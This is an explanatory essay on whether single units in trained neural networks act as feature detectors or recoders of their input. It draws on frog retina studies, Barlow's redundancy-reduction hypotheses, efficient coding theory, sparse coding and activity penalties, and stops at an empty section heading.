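# Whether Single Units in Trained Neural Networks Detect Specific Features or Recode Their Input

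## The two accounts of what a unit does

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, by passing numbers through many small computing elements called units. Engineers choose how the units connect, but training determines what each unit responds to by adjusting the network's internal numbers a little at a time until the outputs come close to the ones the engineers want. Researchers therefore have to find out what a particular unit does by experiment, much as physiologists do with nerve cells.

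Researchers who have studied single units disagree about what they do. On one account, a unit detects a particular feature of the input, such as a curve, a dog's snout or a word in French, and often one the network needs for its trained task. On the other, a unit helps to re-express the whole input in a more useful form, and it need not stand for anything a person could name. This recoding account comes from efficient coding, the theory that sensory neurons transmit as much information about natural inputs as their limits allow. They do this partly by removing redundancy, which is information that several signals share.

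Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) raises the possibility that researchers reach different conclusions because they study different architectures, train networks on different tasks or use measures of selectivity that can't be compared. Researchers also disagree because the question of whether units detect features or recode their input combines several questions.

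### Units, layers and channels

A unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function *f*:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b, activation = f(z)

The activation is the number the unit outputs for that input. A common choice of *f* is the rectified linear function, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights and the bias. Units that work in parallel form a layer, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next.

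*Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2015) points out that a single unit can usually separate two kinds of input only where a flat boundary divides them. So when a unit deep in a network responds to dogs in any pose, most of that ability comes from the layers before it.

Image networks usually have convolutional layers, which apply each filter, a small set of weights, at every position in the image. Each filter produces a map of activations called a channel. Researchers generally count a channel as one unit because all its activations come from the same weights. Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, compare a channel to a cell type in the retina, since the cells of each type also tile the visual field and do the same job everywhere.

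The reason to study single units rather than mixtures of them is that *f* acts on each unit separately. Without *f*, the choice of units would be arbitrary, because one could replace a layer's activations with any reversible mixture of them, adjust the next layer's weights to undo the mixing, and get exactly the same outputs. With *f*, the mixing can no longer always be undone. For example, if two units have sums of 1 and −1, ReLU turns them into 1 and 0. If the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, the sums become 0 and about −1.41, and ReLU turns both into 0. Rotating back still gives 0 and 0, so the first unit's signal is lost. Reordering the units or rescaling them by positive factors can still be undone, but every other reversible mixing changes the result for at least some inputs when ReLU is applied.

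A network's own units are therefore a more sensible place to look for features than arbitrary mixtures of units, but training is not guaranteed to give each unit a single meaning. Under the superposition hypothesis, for example, a layer represents more features than it has units. Units are also practical to study, because a researcher can record every unit's response to every training image, whereas a physiologist samples only a few cells with a few stimuli.

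### The frog's eye and the feature detector

The idea of feature detectors came largely from work on frogs. *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959) reports recordings from single fibres of the optic nerve, which carries the retina's output to the brain. Earlier physiologists had tested such fibres with small spots of light. Lettvin's group instead put the frog's eye at the centre of an aluminium hemisphere and used magnets to move discs, squares and strips across its inner surface.

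"What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain" reports four main groups of fibres. One kept firing for as long as a sharp edge stayed in view, another responded to small dark convex shapes, another to moving edges, and another to dimming. The convexity fibres stayed silent when a long straight edge crossed their field, or when the experimenters waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass taken from a frog's viewpoint. They fired when a fly-sized object moved against the photograph, but not when the same object was fixed to the photograph and moved with it. Dimming the light about 300-fold made little difference. The experimenters were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

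Lettvin and colleagues named each fibre after the quality that excited it most, and researchers still name units in trained networks this way. The name describes the fibre's response, and it would take a different experiment to show that a frog snaps at a fly because that fibre fired. The same paper also contains much of the recoding account. Lettvin and colleagues treat the four groups of fibres as four maps of the retina, layered in the brain, that together express the whole image in new terms. They suggest that the brain could pick out an object as an area over which the combination of the four groups' responses changes little. Read this way, a bug perceiver also supplies one of the coordinates in which the image is re-expressed.

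The physiologist Horace Barlow had recorded from the same kind of cell a few years before. In *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons* (1969), he recalled that at first neither he nor Keffer Hartline, another pioneer of frog recordings, believed much of what Lettvin reported. One claim they doubted was that some cells fire for movement in one direction and not the other. Barlow was fully convinced only when he and a colleague saw the effect themselves in rabbits.

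By 1969 Barlow thought the hard part of recognising a pattern was not responding when the input contains only some of its parts. He also suggested that a cell's graded response might signal the degree of certainty that its trigger feature, the pattern that sets it off, is present. For a cell that responds to brightening, he took "the light has not increased" as the null hypothesis, calculated the probability of the observed light under it, and plotted the negative logarithm of that probability as the ideal response. Cells in the cat's retina behaved somewhat like this, except that their firing levelled off at around 100 impulses per second.

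In one special case, an artificial unit can output a certainty of this kind exactly. The function *f* must be a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, and the inputs must be independent of one another given whether the pattern y or its rival y′ is present. *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* shows that the activation then equals the probability of y given the inputs if the weights are wⱼ = log [p(xⱼ|y) / p(xⱼ|y′)] and the bias is log [p(y) / p(y′)]. Natural data seldom meet the independence condition, which is one reason to use several layers.

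This suggests defining a feature detector as a unit that responds to one kind of pattern and whose response later layers use as evidence that the pattern is present. Showing the unit many inputs tests only the first condition. The older physiological usage was looser. Mollon (1977), in *The Feature Detector*, applied the term to neurons apparently designed to detect either what matters immediately to the animal or what is especially informative for identifying objects, and these criteria can pick out different cells.

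### Barlow's three hypotheses

Barlow set out the alternatives in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (1961). He asked what sensory relays are for. A relay is any station where nerve cells receive messages from the senses and pass on altered ones. He thought that studying relays with no idea of their purpose was like studying a wing without knowing that birds fly. He suggested three purposes.

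The "password" hypothesis is based on animal behaviour. A small moving object makes a frog turn, hop and snap, while a large one overhead may make it dive for cover. If particular stimuli release particular actions, something in the sensory pathway must distinguish those stimuli from all others, and this may be the purpose of the relays. Barlow cited the frog recordings, then new, as strikingly consistent with this hypothesis.

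Relays might instead be control points, where other parts of the nervous system regulate what gets through. The control could be as crude as making all signals stronger or weaker, or specific enough to change which input pattern a relay passes on.

Barlow gave most of his pages to recoding. On this hypothesis, a relay rewrites its messages to reduce redundancy while losing comparatively little information. It represents common messages with few nerve impulses and rare events with more. Later researchers took up this idea as the efficient coding hypothesis, though *The Computational Lens* (2023) remarks that each of them may define it slightly differently.

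According to Barlow, detecting passwords and closing a gate both discard most of the incoming information, while recoding discards the redundancy and tries to keep the rest. Forty years later, in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow (2001) wrote that a true redundancy-reducing code is reversible, so the input could be reconstructed from the output, while a selective code permanently loses part of the input. By then he also thought he had overemphasized compression, and that the best way to code information depends enormously on its use.

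A recoder, then, is a unit that helps re-express the input in a more usable form, for instance with less redundancy, without standing for one pattern. That sounds like the opposite of a detector, but an example from the 1961 paper shows how close the two can come. Two fibres, A and B, enter a relay, and two fibres, X and Y, leave it. In any short interval each fibre either fires or stays silent. Suppose A and B both fire fairly seldom, and B hardly ever fires without A. To save impulses, the relay gives silence to the commonest input and a double impulse to the rarest, which leaves the two middling inputs to share the single impulses:

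| Input | How often | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | Commonest | silent | silent |
| A alone | Fairly seldom | fires | silent |
| A and B together | Fairly seldom | silent | fires |
| B alone | Rarest | fires | fires |

The code loses nothing, since each input has its own output. Yet X now fires exactly when A and B differ. A physiologist who recorded from X would report a disagreement detector, and would be right about when it fires, although no behaviour or goal had any part in producing it. The frequencies of the inputs did all the work. (Y simply copies B.)

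Barlow expected the same on a larger scale. He thought that removing redundancy stage by stage should lead to cells whose single impulses correspond to complex features, and he speculated, for amusement, that one active cell at the highest level might represent an entire scene. In 1972 he explicitly joined the two accounts. One of his five "dogmas", as listed in Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow*, is that trigger features match redundant patterns of stimulation. So a sharply selective unit is not by itself evidence against recoding. Fibre X is a product of recoding that responds like a detector, and whether it functions as one depends on what the cells after it do.

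### Four questions in one

"Does this unit detect a feature or recode its input?" can mean at least four things:

- How narrow is the unit's response?
- Did the trained task shape it, or did the statistics of the inputs?
- Does it have one meaning, or several?
- Do later layers use it as a detector's output?

A unit is task-specific if the outputs the network learned to produce shaped it more than the statistics of its inputs did.

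The answers can vary independently. Imagine a network that sorts photographs into ten classes, five of animals and five of vehicles, and in it these four invented units:

| Unit | Response | Mainly shaped by | Meaning | Use by later layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve unit: fires for an arc at one angle | Narrow | Statistics of photographs; useful for many tasks | One | Evidence of a curve, for building wheels and ears |
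| Lorry unit: fires for lorries | Narrow | The trained classes | One | Evidence for the output "lorry" |
| Blend unit: varies with lighting, colour and texture in almost every picture | Broad | Statistics of photographs | No single pattern | One ingredient among many |
| Animal–vehicle unit: high for every animal, low for every vehicle | Broad | The trained classes | One contrast | Evidence for half the classes against the other half |

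The curve unit and the lorry unit are both detectors, but only the lorry unit is task-specific. The blend unit is the standard example of a recoder. The animal–vehicle unit is hard to classify because it is as broad as a recoder and as task-specific as the lorry unit. A variant that is high for dogs, horses, lorries, ships and bicycles and low for the other five classes would be even harder to classify. Four units that each split the classes in a different way could distinguish up to sixteen classes. None of them would detect anything with a name, but all of them would behave as they do because of the task, and together they would form a compact code. They would be task-specific recoders, which fit neither "detector" nor "recoder of input statistics".

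Real networks contain something similar. In *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020) examined the 512 units near the output of a network trained to identify faces, using 22,357 images of 3,531 people. Every unit separated identities to a statistically reliable degree. On average, differences between people accounted for 69% of the variance in a unit's response, while gender and viewpoint each accounted for less than half a percent. Part of this gap arises because there were so many people and so few pictures of each that identity would account for about 16% by chance. The units were far from redundant, since 95% of the correlations between pairs were below 0.17 in size. Sixteen units picked at random identified faces with a score of 0.95, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and even two units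 reached 0.72. The units carry the identity information that the task requires, but it is spread across them instead of each person having a separate unit.

There is also evidence that units can look meaningful without training on a task. Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026), in *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, built an eleven-layer image network without using labels. Each layer passes its input through fixed filters and keeps only the directions in which the results vary most across natural images. The researchers showed people pictures that drove a last-layer channel strongly up or strongly down, and asked which of two further sets matched. People chose correctly 87% of the time, compared with 96% for a conventional network trained on labelled images and 50% for guessing. The fixed filters respond to oriented edges, so the design supplied some of the structure, but an untrained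 network with the same design reached only 68%. People's ability to recognise what a unit responds to is therefore weak evidence that a task shaped it.

How later layers use a unit is the hardest of the four to infer from its responses. After 1962, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported cells in the cat's visual cortex that prefer bars and edges, most researchers assumed that such cells detect the boundaries of objects. Sejnowski and Lehky (1987), in *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing*, doubted that a cell's function could be inferred from its response. Boundaries are rare in images, yet most cells in visual cortex prefer bars and edges, and the same cells also respond, more weakly, to texture and gradual shading. The cells might equally help compute how a surface curves, and Sejnowski and Lehky set up a network to compute curvature from shading. The full title of Lehky and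 Sejnowski's 1988 follow-up paper, *Network model of shape-from-shading*, includes their conclusion that function arises from both "receptive and projective fields". A unit's receptive field is the set of inputs that drive it, and its projective field is the set of later units that it drives.

### Which claims are rivals

Many claims that are treated as opposed are compatible. A highly selective unit can belong to a redundancy-reducing code, as Barlow's fibre X does, and a unit that responds broadly can still be task-specific, as the face units are. Training on a task also does not determine whether early units will select features or preserve the input. Lindsey and colleagues trained two-part networks to sort small images into ten classes, with a "retina" of two layers feeding a "brain". They kept the task the same and varied the brain's depth. When the brain was shallow, the retina's output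 became nonlinear, lost more of the image and was better at extracting features relevant to the classes. When the brain was deep, the retina passed on a nearly linear and much more faithful version of the image. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that feature extraction and efficient coding are two ends of a spectrum, and that an animal's place on it depends on how much neural circuitry comes after the eye.

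Two claims are rivals if they make different predictions about the same thing. The claim that the task shaped a unit and the claim that the input statistics did are rivals in this sense. Retraining the network on the same pictures with different labels should make a task-specific unit vanish or change, while a unit that reflects the statistics of the pictures should come back in much the same form. Selecting and preserving are also rivals, but they describe a whole layer, which either retains enough information to reconstruct the input or does not, whatever any one unit responds to. The claims that a unit has one meaning or several are rivals once an observer has fixed the range of inputs, because a unit that responds only to curves in photographs may respond to something else in X-rays. Claims about use also compete, since either later layers use the unit's activation as evidence for one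 pattern, or the activation matters only in combination with others. Distinguishing between these requires changing the activation and measuring the effect downstream.

Some units in a network can detect features while most recode their input. A well-documented curve detector therefore refutes only the claim that no unit detects anything.

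## What efficient coding predicts for single units

Efficient coding is the most precise form of the recoding account, because it derives a cell's best response from measurable statistics of the input. Most of the work concerns animal eyes, but the mathematics applies to any units that pass on a signal.

### Entropy, capacity and redundancy

Claude Shannon's information theory, which he published in 1948, measures information by surprise. A message with probability P carries −log₂ P bits, so a message that was certain to arrive carries none. The average over all messages is the entropy:

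H = −Σ P(m) log₂ P(m)

The capacity C is the most information that a set of cells could carry. If there are *l* cells and each has N distinguishable response levels, C = *l* log₂ N. The cells reach it only if they use every combination of levels equally often. Redundancy is the fraction of the capacity that goes unused:

R = 1 − H/C

Atick (1992), in *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?*, splits this into two parts. If H(i) is the entropy of cell i taken alone, then

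R = (1/C) [C − Σ H(i)] + (1/C) [Σ H(i) − H]

The first bracket is positive when single cells use some response levels more than others. The second is positive when the cells' responses depend on one another, so that several cells carry the same information. Written English illustrates the proportions. An alphabet of 26 letters and a space could carry up to 4.76 bits per character. Unequal letter frequencies reduce this to 4.03 bits, and dependence between letters reduces it further to about 1.4. Unequal use wastes about 15% of the capacity, and dependence wastes about 55%. Atick thinks the proportions are similar in many natural sensory signals.

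Real cells are also noisy, so some of the entropy in their responses has nothing to do with the stimulus. The mutual information between a stimulus x and a response y leaves that part out:

I(x; y) = H(y) − H(y|x)

Here H(y|x) is the entropy that remains in the response when the stimulus is known. An efficient code is the solution to an optimisation problem: choose the encoder's settings θ to

maximise I(x; y), subject to cost(θ) ≤ c

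Efficient coding conserves whatever resource is scarce. Nerve impulses use a lot of energy, and *Efficient Temporal Coding in the Early Visual System* states that the human optic nerve has about a million fibres for a hundred million photoreceptors. Maximizing information has no solution without noise or some other limit, because a cell with unlimited precision could carry unlimited information. An ordinary artificial unit is close to that case, since it outputs a precise number and isn't restricted by noise or energy unless the designers add a substitute. The predictions below therefore apply to a trained network only if something in its design or training imposes similar limits.

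Mutual information is hard to measure directly because N cells that can each be active or silent have 2ᴺ possible joint responses. *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) puts the limit for directly estimating all the response probabilities at about ten cells. Researchers have mostly tested consequences of efficient coding instead.

### Using the whole response range

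Consider one noiseless cell whose response r can lie anywhere between 0 and r_max. It carries the most information if it uses all its levels equally often. Suppose its input is contrast, c, with probability density P(c), and its response r = g(c) rises with contrast. The probability in a small interval of contrast must equal the probability in the matching interval of response, so P(r) dr = P(c) dc. Setting P(r) to the constant 1/r_max and integrating gives

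g(c) = r_max × ∫ P(c′) dc′, taken from the lowest contrast up to c

The best response curve is therefore the cumulative distribution of the input. It is steepest at the most common contrasts, where the cell most often has to distinguish similar values.

Simon Laughlin tested this prediction in 1981 on the large monopolar cells of the blowfly's eye, which respond to contrast. He measured the contrasts in dry woodland and lakeside vegetation, calculated the predicted curve, and recorded the cells' responses to sudden brightening and dimming. The responses closely matched the curve, and many researchers regard this result as the first experimental support for Barlow's theory.

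Park and Pillow (2026), in *Bayesian efficient coding*, reanalysed Laughlin's data and found a better fit with the response curve that minimises the average of |error|ᵖ when an ideal decoder estimates the contrast from the response. With p = ½, this curve's root-mean-square distance from the ten measured points was 0.015, compared with 0.051 for the curve that maximises information. The cells use their middle response levels more often than an information-maximising cell would. Park and Pillow chose the exponent to fit the data, which gives their theory an advantage over one with no adjustable parameters. However, they also cite a derivation by Schaffner and colleagues in which the same exponent maximises the expected reward of an animal that repeatedly chooses between two options. The classic evidence for pure information transmission may therefore partly reflect the harm that errors do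 to the fly.

A unit should use all its response levels equally often only if the limit is on the range of its responses. In *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation*, Simoncelli and Olshausen (2001) explain that if the limit is on the mean response, as it would be if impulses used a lot of energy, the best distribution is exponential. Most responses are then weak, and only about 5% exceed three times the mean. They cite Baddeley and colleagues, who found exponentially distributed firing rates in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys viewing natural scenes. A limit on the mean response could therefore explain why a unit is nearly silent for most pictures and strongly active for a few, whatever the unit encodes. All these results concern how a cell should spread its responses along some dimension of the input, but they don't determine which dimension that should be.

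### Decorrelating the inputs

Neighbouring points in a natural image usually have similar brightness, so adjacent photoreceptors send similar signals. Atick and Redlich proposed that the retina removes this correlation. In natural images, power falls roughly as 1/f², where f is spatial frequency, the number of light–dark cycles per degree of visual angle. A filter whose gain rises in proportion to f multiplies the power by f², which makes it equal at all frequencies. This operation, called whitening, is equivalent to removing the correlations between positions.

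The noise in the input has about the same power at every spatial frequency, so a pure whitening filter would amplify it most at high frequencies, where the image has little power. A better filter has a gain that rises with frequency at first and then falls. In bright light, this filter describes a cell excited by light in a small central area and inhibited by light around it, as physiologists find in the retina. In dim light, noise makes up more of the input, so the cell should average over neighbouring points instead. Atick calculated the filters for a series of light levels, changing nothing else between them, and they agreed well with measurements of human contrast sensitivity. He warned that the theory predicts the combined filter of the whole population. It gives a filter for one cell only because he assumed that all the cells have the same receptive field in different places.

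Dan, Atick and Reid tested whitening over time in *Efficient Coding of Natural Scenes in the Lateral Geniculate Nucleus* (1996). They showed films, including *Casablanca*, to anaesthetised cats and recorded from single cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus, the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eye to the cortex. Slow changes dominate natural films, but the power in the responses of 51 cells was nearly flat between 3 and 15 cycles per second, varying by about 10% on average. When they showed random flicker, which is already white, the power in the responses rose with frequency. The flatness therefore came from a match between the cells' filtering and natural input. They examined successive moments in one cell's response, so their results can't show whether different cells duplicate one another.

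Eye movements make that question harder to answer. Turner, Sanchez Giraldo and colleagues, in *Stimulus- and goal-oriented frameworks for understanding natural vision*, describe evidence that the small movements of a fixating eye whiten the image at low spatial frequencies before any cell has processed it. Large, rapid gaze shifts don't have this effect. *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes* criticizes earlier tests of decorrelation for omitting these shifts, and it reports redundant coding in the retina under natural stimulation.

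### Two pixels and a free rotation

Even perfect decorrelation would not determine what each cell responds to, and an example with two pixels shows why. Suppose their brightnesses, x₁ and x₂, are Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.8. The information they share is

I(x₁; x₂) = −½ log₂(1 − 0.8²) ≈ 0.74 bits

Their covariance matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 off it. Its eigenvalues, the variances along its natural axes, are 1.8 for the sum (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and 0.2 for the difference (x₁ − x₂)/√2. Sum and difference are uncorrelated. Dividing each by its standard deviation gives two outputs with variance 1:

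z₁ = 0.53x₁ + 0.53x₂  
z₂ = 1.58x₁ − 1.58x₂

A physiologist would describe z₁ as a brightness cell and z₂ as an edge cell. Now rotate the pair by 45 degrees, replacing z₁ and z₂ with (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2:

u₁ = 1.49x₁ − 0.75x₂  
u₂ = −0.75x₁ + 1.49x₂

These outputs also have variance 1 and correlation 0, but each now responds to one pixel and is inhibited by the neighbouring pixel, like a small version of a retinal cell. Any other angle also gives a decorrelated pair. Because the pixels are Gaussian, the two outputs in each pair are also independent, so every angle removes the 0.74 bits that the pixels shared.

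The freedom to rotate the outputs doesn't depend on the inputs being Gaussian. Suppose each output has the same amount of independent Gaussian noise, and the only limit is on the total power of the outputs. A rotation then changes neither the noise statistics nor the total power, and a decoder can undo it, so the mutual information and the accuracy of any estimate of the input stay the same. Only a penalty, limit or requirement that applies to each unit separately can favour one set of axes. In an artificial network, the function *f* can have this effect.

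Atick applied efficient coding to colour vision, considering only the photoreceptors most sensitive to red and to green light. Their signals overlap, so the natural axes are their sum, which carries brightness, and their difference, which carries colour. In goldfish the overlap is small and both axes carry strong signals, so cells can use them directly. In primates the overlap is large, which makes the difference signal weak compared with the noise. Atick proposed that no optic nerve fibre should carry mostly noise, and that the primate retina therefore mixes the two axes, at about 45 degrees, until both outputs are equally reliable. This produces cells that red light excites in the centre and green light inhibits in the surround, which matches recordings. However, the overlaps in his calculation were illustrative values, not measurements. On this account, the feature a primate cell appears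 to detect results from sharing signal evenly between fibres rather than from any behavioural need.

Whether the best code whitens its input depends on what the code is for. Park and Pillow show that when the goal penalises large errors more heavily than maximising information does, the best code can leave its outputs correlated. For the two pixels above, if the encoder treats them alike and has equal noise on both outputs and high signal power, their formula for minimising squared error leaves a correlation of 0.5 between the outputs.

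### Sparse codes and why they resemble detectors

A sparse code represents each input with only a few active units out of many. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a model to find such a code for small patches of natural photographs. Every unit i has an activation aᵢ and a pattern φᵢ, and the model rebuilds the patch I as a sum of patterns weighted by their activations. Training minimises

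E = Σₓ [I(x) − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ(x)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ)

where x runs over the pixels. The first term is the error in rebuilding the patch. The second is a penalty on activity, where S can be, for example, the absolute value |aᵢ|, and λ sets its importance. For each patch the model finds the activations that make E smallest, and over many patches it gradually adjusts the patterns. It must also keep the patterns' size in check, since otherwise it could avoid the penalty by making the patterns large and the activations small.

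The penalty applies to each unit separately, so it can settle the rotation. Imagine two independent causes in a scene, s₁ and s₂. Each is absent 90% of the time and otherwise equals 3.16 or −3.16, which gives it a variance of 1. Compare a pair of units that each follow one cause with a pair rotated by 45 degrees:

| | One unit per cause | Rotated by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the units | 0 | 0 |
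| Error in rebuilding the input | 0 | 0 |
| How often each unit is active | 10% | 18.5% |
| Average penalty, \|a₁\| + \|a₂\| | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Only the penalty distinguishes the two codes, and it favours the one whose units each stand for a single cause. The rotated units are uncorrelated but still redundant. When only one cause is present, both respond with equal strength, so the size of one response determines the size of the other. Simoncelli and Olshausen note that, in general, correlations can't identify the final rotation and higher-order statistics are needed, such as how often extreme values occur. Even these don't help with the two Gaussian pixels, because every rotation of a whitened Gaussian has the same distribution.

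Natural images are far from Gaussian, so optimising for sparseness can favour particular axes. Turner and colleagues report that sparse coding and independent component analysis, a related method for finding the most independent axes, both produce localised, oriented filters. Each filter responds to a bar or edge at one place and angle, much as cells in the primary visual cortex do. Neither method uses labels or a task.

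Here the best recoder looks like a set of feature detectors. *Maximal Dependence Capturing as a Principle of Sensory Processing* describes efficient coding as a scheme in which individual neurons are tuned to independent features of natural stimuli and act as independent encoders. But the features are whatever makes the description short. In Olshausen and Field's model, a unit's activation reflects how well its pattern matches the part of the image that the other units have left unexplained, so units with similar patterns compete. Adding or removing units can therefore change what one unit responds to, even if the images stay the same.

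### What Barlow withdrew in 2001

In his 1961 paper, Barlow expected recoding to save both impulses and cells. Forty years later he still believed it saved impulses but no longer believed it saved cells, partly because the human primary visual cortex alone has a billion or so neurons, compared with roughly two million fibres in the two optic nerves. For a time he had hoped that most cortical cells were almost always silent, which would have limited the cortex's capacity, but later recordings showed higher firing rates. If capacity grows from the eye to the cortex but information can't, redundancy must increase.

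Barlow's other reason was that a compressed code is bad for learning. To learn that one event predicts another, an animal has to know how often each occurs. Ten on–off cells can give each of 1,024 events a different label, but if every combination is in use, each cell is active for half of the events, and no cell's activity counts any one of them. Combining the cells gives unreliable estimates, because each cell is also active for hundreds of irrelevant events. In the simpler of two models that Barlow studied with Gardner-Medwin, counting R events reliably and efficiently took about R cells, although log₂ R are enough to label them, so 1,024 events would need about a thousand cells instead of ten.

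Barlow still believed that the brain must discover the redundancy in its input, since an animal learns from regularities. But he now thought the brain should make this redundancy explicit instead of removing it. The code he favoured has many cells, with few active at once, and events that the animal needs to tell apart activate sets of cells that overlap as little as possible. An active cell then signals something rare and informative. He also doubted that Shannon's redundancy was the right measure, because negative correlations between cells increase it even though they reduce overlap and so help with counting.

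In the revised theory, selective units make any later association easier to learn, so their purpose isn't tied to a particular task. Under this theory, redundancy between a network's units counts against compression but not against recoding in the revised sense.

### Stimulus-oriented and goal-oriented accounts

Turner and colleagues divide theories of vision into two groups. Stimulus-oriented theories, such as efficient coding, derive a cell's response from the statistics of natural input. Goal-oriented theories derive it from what the animal or circuit has to do, and in these theories some features matter more than others even if all are equally common. The closest parallels in machine learning are training without labels and training on a labelled task, respectively.

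The same response often fits both. A retinal cell that a bright surround inhibits can be a device for removing the correlations between neighbouring points, or one for finding edges. The predictions differ in these situations:

| Situation | Stimulus-oriented prediction | Goal-oriented prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Two features are equally common and equally easy to encode, but only one is useful | Responses carry both | Responses favour the useful one |
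| The task changes and the inputs stay the same | No change | Responses change |
| The inputs change and the task stays the same | Responses follow the new statistics | Responses change only if the task now calls for a different solution |

The usual evidence that neurons serve an animal's goals is that they respond selectively to useful features. Turner and colleagues describe retinal circuits that extract the direction of motion, often at the expense of other information. In mice, the preferred directions of these cells match the image motion the animal causes by advancing, retreating, rising or falling. However, an animal's own movements also determine which motions its retina receives most often, so a stimulus-oriented theory might predict the same match. *Optimization in Visual Motion Estimation* notes that generally efficient codes can produce motion-sensitive neurons when motion is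 a prominent part of the input.

Discarding a feature doesn't prove a goal either. *Optimal feature encoding in early vision* describes a theory in which limits on processing and energy force the visual system to keep only the features that transmit the most information for the resources they use. In a simple example from Park and Pillow, a stimulus has two independent dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 10. One encoder reduces the uncertainty about the first dimension to 1 and ignores the second dimension. Another reduces both uncertainties to 5. The first encoder carries more information because the product of the remaining uncertainties is smaller, at 10 rather than 25. If the aim is to keep the total variance small, the second encoder is better.

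A cleaner test is to change the task while keeping the inputs the same. Geisler and colleagues, cited by Turner and colleagues, calculated the best filters for different tasks on natural images. For telling foreground from background, the filters were either parallel or perpendicular to the boundaries of surfaces. For identifying patches of an image, the filters' orientations were less sharply divided, and the filters were more like those of cells in the primary visual cortex. This shows that a task can shape filters, but it doesn't show that a task shaped the filters in the brain.

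Each account may hold in different places. Turner and colleagues suggest that cells serving many later purposes should come close to an efficient code, while cells serving one behaviour may depart from it. Atick earlier made a similar distinction between species. An animal with very specific needs could rely on "bug detectors" early in its visual pathway, whereas an animal that has to adapt to changing surroundings does better to recode its input without losing much information.

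Park and Pillow put both accounts into one formula by letting the researcher choose what counts as a loss. If the loss is the uncertainty left about the whole stimulus, in bits, the result is classical efficient coding. If it is the uncertainty about one variable that matters to the animal, the code is goal-oriented. However, different combinations of inputs, limits and losses can explain the same cell. For a blowfly neuron that responds to horizontal motion, the best-fitting exponent was 5.75 if they assumed Gaussian inputs and 8.5 if they assumed that extreme motions were more common. Researchers therefore need to know which inputs and limits shaped a cell before they can infer the loss from its response curve.

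## Why a unit might carry one feature or several

Removing the correlations between a layer's outputs does not fix the orientation of its axes, as the two-pixel example showed, so something else must determine whether a unit responds to one feature or a mixture. Researchers have proposed that this could depend on a penalty on activity, a shortage of units, chance events in training, or the ambiguity of overlapping patterns.

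### The price of activity

Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) showed in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* that pressure to keep activity low, whether from energy use or a training penalty, can favour representing features in separate units if activations can't be negative.

Take two independent variables, x and y, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the cost of a code be the sum of its units' mean squared activations. The simplest code gives each variable its own unit. The mean of x² is 1/3, so this code costs 2/3. Now rotate the pair by 45 degrees. The scaled difference (x − y)/√2 can fall to −0.71, so it needs a constant added to keep it from going negative:

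z₁ = (x + y)/√2  
z₂ = (x − y + 1)/√2

Each of these units has a mean square of 7/12, for a total of 7/6. A later layer can recover x and y equally well from either code, and the total variance is 1/6 in both. The total mean square is higher here only because the units' averages rise from 0.5 to 0.71.

The same holds for other mixtures. If two independent variables each range from −a to a around their averages, a unit that gives them weights m₁ and m₂ needs a baseline of a(|m₁| + |m₂|) to stay non-negative. The square of this baseline includes the term 2a²|m₁||m₂|, which is zero only if one of the weights is zero. So among linear codes with the same total variance, mean squared activity is lowest when no unit responds to more than one variable.

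Whittington and colleagues first published this theorem without restricting it to linear codes, and corrected it after Jacob Zavatone-Veth found an error in the proof. Their counterexample uses pairs of units, one active when a mixture is above its average and the other when it is below. Such a pair needs no baseline, and the code has half the activity penalty of the best linear code with read-out weights of the same overall size. The penalty is also the same at every rotation, because the squares of the two activations in a pair add up to the square of the mixture. So if a layer uses pairs like these, which ReLU units can easily form, the activity penalty does not favor separating the variables.

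For nonlinear networks the evidence is therefore experimental. Whittington and colleagues first trained shallow linear networks on mixtures of six independent variables. The hidden units separated the variables only when training kept activations non-negative and penalized both activity and large weights. They then trained ReLU networks with five hidden layers under the same constraints. When the inputs were a nonlinear function of the variables, the variables were still mixed in the early layers but became separated in the later ones. Many ordinary networks use ReLU and penalize large weights, but fewer penalize activity, so the theory doesn't automatically apply to them.

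The variables don't have to be independent either. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) point out that the baseline depends on the lowest value a mixture takes. Suppose the points (x, y) fill only a diamond whose corners are the midpoints of the square's sides, so that x and y are never both extreme. The two variables are still uncorrelated. Separate units now have a total mean squared activity of 7/12, but mixed units need smaller baselines and total only 1/3. Conversely, correlated variables still belong on separate units if every combination of their extremes occurs. Dorrell and colleagues also built a data set in which removing a single point changed the optimal linear code from separate to mixed.

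They found a similar pattern in a small ReLU network that had to report which region of an image contained a lit pixel and where in that region it was. When region and position were independent, and training penalized activity and weights, hidden units followed one or the other. Leaving out extreme combinations of region and position made the units mix the two. Correlating region and position while keeping every combination possible caused less mixing.

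A unit that follows only one variable can be a product of recoding, as Barlow's fibre X is. The task may still determine which variables get units, since Whittington and colleagues note that their theory requires units only for variables that something reads out.

### More features than units

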